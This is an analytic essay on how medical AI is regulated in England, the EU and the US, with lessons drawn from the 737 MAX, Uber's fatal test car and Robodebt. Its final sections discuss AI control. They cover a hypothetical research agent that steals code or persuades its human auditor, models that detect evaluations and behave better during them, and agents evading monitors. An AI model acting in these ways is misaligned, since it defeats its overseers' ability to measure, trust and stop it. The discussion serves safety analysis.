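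The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people. It used national polling, discussions with industry and professional groups, and workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. In its summary of the call for evidence, the MHRA (2026) reports that most health professionals, healthcare providers and companies wanted significant reform of the rules but not a complete overhaul. Among patients and the public, 34% wanted significant reform and 35% wanted an overhaul. Respondents broadly agreed that one-off approvals cannot adequately assess performance and risk, but disagreed about whether the clinician, the provider or the manufacturer should be liable for harm.

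The consultation is good evidence of what people want and where they think the rules fail, but it cannot show whether staged authorisation or lifelong monitoring would reduce harm. Respondents to the call for evidence chose to take part, so their views may not be typical.

### The government's response

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. According to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the next steps are:

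| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | By the end of December 2026 |
| Consultation on which AI products are devices, and in which class | Starts in 2027 |
| Plan with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | By spring 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | The government will "explore" it, with no date |

Accepting a recommendation therefore commits the government to less than it may seem. The response has not changed the law, and "exploring" a new route to market could end with a decision not to create one.

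The MHRA has moved fastest on its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test regulatory approaches with real products under supervision. The third phase has three years of funding and focuses on monitoring devices after launch. The MHRA planned to choose the first companies in November 2026. Their trials could supply some of the evidence that the consultation could not, especially if the MHRA publishes the failures.

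Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely. HSSIB's earlier finding that nobody enforced the NHS's existing digital safety standards nationally supports her concern. Fining manufacturers would not solve this, because hospitals are responsible for much of the work that isn't being done.

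### The EU AI Act

The EU's medical device regulation, which has applied since 2021, still sets the main rules for medical AI. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI devices that need an outside review under device law. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment will therefore be high-risk, but many AI scribes will not.

These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for products that other EU safety laws already cover, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first group includes software for triaging emergency patients, and the second includes medical devices.

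The Act divides the work between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital. The provider has to:

- assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- use suitable training data and test the system's accuracy
- design the system so that it records events and people can oversee it
- explain its limits in the instructions
- monitor it after sale

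The hospital must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are suitable. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, the hospital must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

The hospital must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in the first Lahore trial. The requirement for authority and support could help more, because a nurse on Duke's sepsis programme could use it to argue for time to read charts or for the right to report a bad threshold.

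The Act has two weaknesses for medical AI. Its duties mostly do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless the system's design later changes significantly, so a hospital could have old and new tools under different rules. The duties may also be reduced, since in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements would not apply directly, partly because manufacturers complained of having to satisfy two overlapping laws.

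### Who does what in the United States

American oversight is divided among more bodies, and none of them is responsible for how a whole deployment works.

The FDA regulates device manufacturers but does not generally regulate how doctors practise. Since 2022, Congress has allowed it to approve a manufacturer's planned changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a chest X-ray tool could retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided the new version passed a test that the FDA had already accepted. This is a good way to handle expected updates, and the manufacturer must set the pass mark before seeing the result. But a plan written for the product cannot cover every change in a hospital's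 staffing or patients. Britain's draft guidance will address updates too, and the EU's AI Act also allows changes that were planned and assessed at the start.

A separate federal office certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. Since January 2025, the rules have required developers that supply predictive tools with certified systems to show users how the tools were trained and tested, among other details. The rules cover some tools that the FDA does not review. In December 2025, the office proposed dropping these requirements, so hospitals may lose access to this information.

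States license hospitals and professionals, and some have passed their own AI laws. California requires certain healthcare providers to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy on its own. A company selling nationwide has to follow each state law that applies to its product.

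The Joint Commission is the largest of the private accreditors that inspect hospitals, and hospitals can use its accreditation to show that they meet most of Medicare's safety conditions. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on how hospitals should govern AI, protect patients' data, monitor quality, assess risk and bias, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance addresses how hospitals deploy AI, which the FDA mostly does not regulate. But it is voluntary, so hospitals can ignore it, including those that need it most.

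The Joint Commission has since added a voluntary AI certification. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) describes it as designed for organizations ranging from major health systems to small rural clinics. Certification may give managers a reason to fund monitoring, but a certification that a tiny clinic can achieve may not require much of a large hospital.

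The rules for generative AI are the least settled. In October 2026, American and British regulators were still discussing how to design rules that suit it better, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. A language model can answer almost any question, so it fits badly into a regulatory system that starts with a single intended use.

### What is binding in late 2026

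| Rule or guidance | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| British device regulations | Mainly manufacturers | Binding |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturers and deployers in England | Binding, but poorly enforced |
| The National Commission's 44 recommendations | Government, regulators and the NHS | Accepted, but not law |
| EU device regulation | Manufacturers, and some hospitals that modify devices | Binding |
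| EU AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices | Providers and deployers | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| US device law | Mainly manufacturers | Binding, though FDA guidance is not |
| US rules on information about predictive tools | Developers of certified record systems | Took effect in January 2025, with repeal proposed that December |
| Joint Commission's AI guidance and certification | Hospitals | Voluntary |

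Most binding rules concern the product. The main exception is DCB0160, which requires a hospital in England to assess its own deployment. Hospitals everywhere also have general duties to provide safe care and protect patients' data, and American hospitals have to look for decision support tools that may discriminate.

### One alert threshold under three systems

In the earlier example, a hospital raises the threshold on its sepsis alert. Here we assume that the tool is a medical device and that its manufacturer lets customers choose a threshold within a stated range.

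| | England | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess the change? | The hospital, through its clinical safety officer | The hospital must stay within the instructions, and from August 2028 must also monitor the effect | No specific federal rule requires an assessment |
| Whom must the hospital tell? | Normally nobody outside | Normally nobody, but from August 2028 the provider and authorities if it finds a danger | Normally nobody, unless the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury |
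| Who can stop it? | The hospital, the MHRA for an unsafe device, or the care regulator for an unsafe service | The hospital or the national authority | The hospital, the FDA for an unsafe device, or the state for an unsafe hospital |

A hospital that chose a threshold outside the range in the vendor's instructions could take on a manufacturer's duties. Under EU device law, this may happen when a hospital modifies a device in a way that could affect its compliance. The AI Act will have a similar rule for substantial modifications. An American hospital could also face such duties if it significantly changes a device's performance. The same adjustment might therefore be routine with one vendor's product and a regulatory problem with another's, depending on how much freedom each vendor's instructions allow.

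If the American tool meets the Cures Act's four conditions, it is not a device and the FDA has no role. The hospital might then have to rely on its own committee, if it has one. Many sepsis tools probably fail the conditions because they support urgent decisions, but hundreds of hospitals adopted the first Epic Sepsis Model without FDA authorisation.

England has the clearest written rule, but its advantage may be small in practice because a hospital that skips the assessment is unlikely to be challenged. In all three systems, the hospital can normally make the change without outside approval.

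That is probably right for a single threshold. Epic's second sepsis model alone runs in hundreds of hospitals, and a regulator that had to approve every adjustment would cause long delays and lack the local knowledge to judge each one. A better rule would require the manufacturer to publish how sensitivity and false alerts change across the permitted range. The hospital would record why it chose its setting, name a person who can reverse it, and check after a few months how often staff acted on the alerts. An inspector could then read the record, which would take far less time than repeating the analysis.

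### Small hospitals and slow approvals

Even this much work is a greater burden for small hospitals. If assessing a tool takes 200 hours, that is 12 minutes per bed in a hospital with 1,000 beds and four hours per bed in one with 50. The small hospital is also less likely to employ anyone who can do the assessment.

Money would not entirely solve the problem, because a small hospital also has too few patients to detect a decline quickly. The hospital in the earlier control-chart example, with 30 sepsis cases a month, took four to five months to notice a fall in its model's sensitivity. A hospital with five cases a month would take about a year and a half under the same three-standard-error rule. If a law simply required every hospital to monitor its tools, many of the resulting charts would be of little use.

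Regulators could reduce both problems by making manufacturers pool results from their customers and report any decline in performance. The National Commission recommended more regular performance reports and a clearer process for manufacturers to report declines, according to HTN. A small hospital would still need somebody to watch for local faults, such as missing data, but it would not have to estimate the model's sensitivity from a handful of cases. It could also share a clinical safety officer with neighbouring hospitals.

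Companies object that more rules could keep useful tools from patients. In the call for evidence, one industry organisation warned that "excessively burdensome frameworks" could do this, and a health professional complained that the NHS's existing route was too restrictive. Both may have their own reasons for wanting less paperwork, but delay can harm patients. At the worked example's rough rate of one life saved per 1,000 admissions, a one-year delay at a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would result in about 20 preventable deaths.

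Delaying the first Epic model for the same time would have done much less harm, because its alerts would seldom have led Michigan's staff to treat anyone sooner, and checking them would have taken time from other patients. Regulators cannot tell whether they are delaying a useful tool until they have evidence from real use.

Staged authorisation is attractive because it lets some patients benefit while the evidence comes in. The Commission suggests starting with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. That protects the first patients, but the early results will then come from hospitals with unusually good staff and data. A regulator could fully authorise a tool based on results from places like Duke, and the tool could then be used in hospitals with no relay nurse and nobody to notice a frozen data feed. The later stages should therefore include some ordinary hospitals,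 with extra help if they need it, before the regulator lifts the restrictions.

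## The same analysis in aviation, driving, public services and AI companies

Aviation regulators have far more experience approving dangerous machines than health regulators have approving AI, but their approvals can fail too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and by March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed. Official inquiries into the 737 MAX, an Uber test car and an Australian welfare scheme could obtain internal records and question the people involved. Researchers studying hospitals can seldom do this, so the inquiries give better evidence of what managers knew and when.

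### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engines' position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one.

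In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the tail surface that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded some of the warnings in the maintenance log but not this remedy. The next day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after similar false readings, killing 157.

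*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo and tried to cut costs and keep to its schedule. A 2013 email shows that the company planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training.

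Boeing did not tell MAX pilots that MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA or the airlines, and the law did not require it to.

The FAA also let some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, but did not report them to the FAA. Both problems were factors in the crashes. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The committee's staff took that as evidence that the rules were flawed.

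One party's staff wrote this account. Both airlines faced allegations of poor maintenance, and the captain of the Ethiopian flight had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. Maintenance and training may explain part of what happened, but they do not excuse Boeing for withholding information that any crew would have needed.

In the Lahore trials, physicians knew that they were reading a chatbot's advice and could doubt it. The Lion Air pilots, by contrast, had to catch errors by a system that Boeing had not told them about, and a Boeing test had suggested that pilots might be too slow. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor how long reviewers took in its tests and how many errors they caught.

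The comparison has limits. MCAS moved the aircraft itself, so it resembles an autonomous insulin pump more than a sepsis alert. Boeing could also correct it once for the whole fleet because every 737 MAX ran the same software, whereas a sepsis model may need a different threshold in each hospital.

### Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

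The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect this.

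The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the crash would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had designed the system to wait one second in this situation, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second, it would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately at the permitted limit would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph.

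That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

Uber had already removed two other safeguards. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. With that braking on, the car avoided the crash in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Together, these decisions left one person as the only protection against errors that Uber expected its experimental system to make.

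Managers hardly supervised the operator. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom looked at the video unless someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's video before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for good performance. The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

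Most experiments on automation bias last an hour or two. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, so her case is a better guide to how attention may fade over months. Her employer also failed to use data it already had. A hospital makes the same mistake if its scribe vendor records how many drafts each doctor signs unchanged and nobody looks at the figures.

Kroll and colleagues describe the Uber operator as a moral crumple zone. This is partly right, since prosecutors charged her and not Uber. But unlike the Lion Air pilots, she knew which system she was supposed to watch. She deserved blame, but so did Uber, which kept one operator per car while it was catching other operators on their phones.

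Unlike most clinicians, she had almost nothing to do for long periods and then only seconds to act. Most clinicians have more time to respond but also have other patients to see, so overload is probably a bigger danger for them than boredom.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software, without machine learning, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights.

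Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six months. Averaged over the year, their income is A$1,000 a fortnight. They would seem to have hidden that income while on benefits, although they had earned nothing in that time. In such cases, the government demanded repayment unless the person could disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

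The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In its July 2023 report, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind did not fit the law. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in draft advice, which officials never had finalised. From 2017 tribunal members ruled against individual debts. The department did not appeal, so no higher body reviewed the averaging rule in public. The government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, after a claimant had sued.

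The American risk score that used cost as a proxy for illness also calculated the wrong thing accurately. Its developers apparently did not notice the problem, whereas Australian officials had legal advice about theirs. Better software would not have helped in the Australian case, because the software averaged correctly. Closer monitoring might not have helped either, because the department treated each successful challenge as an isolated dispute and continued as before.

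More hazard analysis might have made just as little difference. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts hazard analysis to unfair treatment and tries it on recruitment at a manufacturer and a public university. It reports possible hazards in up to 27% of the steps and recommends remedies such as independent review. Staff thought most of the suggestions were appropriate, though the study did not test whether recruitment became fairer. In Australia, lawyers had already identified the hazard, but the scheme had no reviewer with the power to stop it or to publish the advice.

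Robodebt is a better guide to how a health insurer might use software to refuse payment than to how a hospital uses a sepsis alert. The Australian government was the creditor and also decided whether a debt existed, and people who depended on benefits could not go elsewhere. A hospital normally wants its patients to recover, and its staff have professional duties to them. The law also gave Robodebt claimants a clear argument against income averaging, whereas a badly chosen alert threshold is usually legal, so a patient has much less to challenge.

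### Safety institutions in aviation and healthcare

Large airlines have an excellent safety record despite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and people often urge hospitals to copy aviation's safety institutions. The table compares the main ones.

| | Aviation | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | The NTSB investigates airline crashes in the United States | HSSIB investigates selected risks in England; the United States has no national equivalent |
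| Protected reporting | NASA collects confidential reports, and pilots who report an unintentional violation promptly can usually avoid a penalty | Confidential schemes exist, but staff may not know that AI played a part |
| Shared data | Many US airlines pool flight data through a programme run with the FAA | Hospitals rarely pool results for the same AI tool |
| Standard equipment | Aircraft of one type are nearly identical and carry flight recorders | Hospitals run one model with different data and thresholds, and some scribes show no version number |

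The NTSB does not decide who is at fault or liable, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. These limits give people less reason to hide what happened, but they do not fully prevent blame, as the finding against the Tempe operator shows.

Independent investigation would help in healthcare, but investigators first have to learn that something went wrong. Harm from an AI tool is harder to notice than an airliner crash because it can easily be mistaken for the effects of the patient's illness. Protected reporting has the same weakness, because confidentiality does not help staff recognise an AI error.

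Hospitals might therefore gain most from copying aviation's flight recorder. A log of an AI tool's software version, input and output, and of what staff did next, would let investigators reconstruct a case and let hospitals with the same tool compare results. Standardising everything else would be a mistake, because alert thresholds, for example, should reflect each hospital's own patients and staff.

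Even aviation's safety institutions depend on someone acting on the problems they find. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash. In a draft survey obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 49% of responding FAA staff believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report them.

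### The quarrel with model-centred research

"Unsafe at any AUC" (Kroll and colleagues, July 2026) draws six lessons from past disasters and argues that AI companies have not learned them.

| Lesson | An earlier case | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | The space shuttle *Challenger*, launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
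| Incentives favour output over safety | The 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Constant rushing uses up safety margins | The submarine USS *Scorpion*, lost after the navy cut short its overhaul | Companies race to release new models |
| People suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, which changed a risk model's assumptions after an alarming test | Companies sideline research on harms |
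| Safe components do not make a safe system | The Chernobyl nuclear accident | Developers rely on filters and models that check other models |
| Organisations push responsibility onto operators | The Uber crash | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

Kroll and colleagues object that most research on AI safety tries to improve the model, for example through alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, or red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. They accept that such work has value, but say researchers often mistake better performance for safety. A more accurate facial recognition system, for example, makes fewer errors but may make harmful surveillance more effective. They also reject the study of risk "from AI" as such, or from inventions that do not yet exist, because they think it draws attention away from harm in real systems.

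The lessons fit the three cases above well, but they come from organisations that suffered disasters. Many companies rush, and most never have a catastrophe. A stronger study would compare organisations under similar pressure to find what the safe ones did differently. Some of the examples are also weak. The US Navy, for instance, never established why the *Scorpion* sank. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that little research tests whether popular remedies, such as documenting a model's limits, make anyone safer.

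They want organisations to appoint critics who look for ways a project could fail, but they cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. The *Challenger* engineers gave real warnings and managers overruled them, so critics need the power to affect a decision.

Their most practical example comes from the teams that keep large websites running. Managers agree in advance on an acceptable amount of downtime, called an error budget. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. When a service exceeds its budget, the team postpones new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can override this rule, but they then have to explain their decision in a formal review.

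A hospital could do something similar by deciding before launch that it will suspend a sepsis model if an audit finds that sensitivity has fallen below, say, 65%. Staff would then not have to argue for stopping the tool while everyone is busy. However, a hospital should not treat a certain number of patient injuries as acceptable, as one might treat a certain amount of downtime.

### STPA inside an AI company

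*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines a hypothetical AI company that uses a language model as a research agent. The agent writes code and runs experiments, and it can read confidential files and browse the web. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent. A weaker model that the company does trust checks the agent's work, and a person audits anything suspicious. A security team can shut the agent down.

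Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement, covering the risk that the agent might try to send the company's code outside. Mylius used the four kinds of unsafe control action described earlier to ask how the same loss could occur. In one such action, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown.

In his scenario, the delay can happen even if the monitoring software works correctly. The company is racing its competitors, and the agent is halfway through an important project. The security team persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough, or research managers resist a shutdown and the team lacks the authority to insist. The agent carries on and the theft succeeds. In another scenario, the agent persuades the human auditor that suspicious code is harmless, and nobody checks the auditor's decision.

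Mylius presents these as causes that the safety case should address, though he notes that the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. The delayed shutdown resembles what happened at Boeing and the FAA, where people knew of a danger but commercial or institutional pressures delayed action. A safety case that concentrates on whether a monitor can detect an attack can easily leave out this kind of delay.

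The study does not show how common such failures are. It covers an invented company, develops only four unsafe actions in detail, and has no comparison with a second team using another method. All six losses it lists are losses to the company, such as stolen code, fines and damage to its reputation. Mylius says a full analysis could include other people's losses, and it should, since a stolen model could harm people with no connection to the company. He recommends a trial on a real system that would record both the cost and any new hazards.

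Some evidence suggests that such a trial would need little staff time. Mylius cites a Google project on service reliability in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate is Google's own, and service failures are easier to count than rare disasters.

AI companies mostly use less structured methods. When Mylius reviewed their published safety frameworks, he found workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way to identify hazards. Outside checks on how the companies organise their safety work are uncommon, according to more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials who drew up research priorities in Singapore in May 2026. They thought existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which supports Kroll and colleagues'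 view that better models alone are not enough.

### Models that behave differently under test

Alignment researchers reasonably reply that most organisational controls assume people can observe a component and predict what it will do. MCAS was dangerous, but it responded to a false sensor reading in a simulator much as it did in flight, so Boeing's test was informative. Some recent AI models can detect a test and change their behaviour. When the evaluation company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked that it was being tested so often that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment.

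Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, the company would expect to see one case of misbehaviour instead of ten, and would estimate the rate at 0.1%. Running 100,000 tests would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 0.1%. A safety case that relied on this estimate would understate the risk, even if the people who wrote it were honest and well organised.

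The same problem affects staged approval, pilot studies and pass marks, which all assume that behaviour under observation predicts later behaviour. It also affects oversight by other AI systems, which companies increasingly use, because the monitoring model may also behave differently when people check it.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the deception by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI companies can similarly check samples of a model's real work as well as its test results. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the deceptive code, so investigators could find it and ask who had ordered it. Training can make a language model detect tests and behave better during them without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably find this behaviour by inspecting the model.

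Kroll and colleagues are therefore too dismissive of research on models. They are right that unexpected behaviour is not new in engineering. But a component that changes its behaviour when tested poses a different problem from one that surprises its designers, and organisational reform will not solve it. The problem matters less for most of the clinical tools in earlier sections, since a sepsis model that scores blood counts cannot detect whether it is being tested. It could matter more as hospitals adopt agents built on large language models.

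The two approaches depend on each other. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of an agent's attempts to steal code, and the security team stops the agent in time after half of the alarms. The company then prevents 45% of the thefts. Raising detection to 99% would increase that to about 50%, while giving the team enough authority to stop the agent in time after 90% of alarms would increase it to 81%. If the agent learned to evade the monitor and detection fell to 10%, even a team that stopped the agent after every alarm would prevent only 10% of the thefts.

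Alignment and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, can improve the first number. Improving the second requires managers to give staff authority and to accept the losses from stopping valuable work. An outside auditor could measure both. The auditor could test the monitor by planting realistic theft attempts in the agent's ordinary work. The auditor could test the people by triggering a false alarm during an important project and timing how long the team takes to shut the agent down. The second test would be informative even if the agent recognises every evaluation, because it does not rely on the agent's behaviour.
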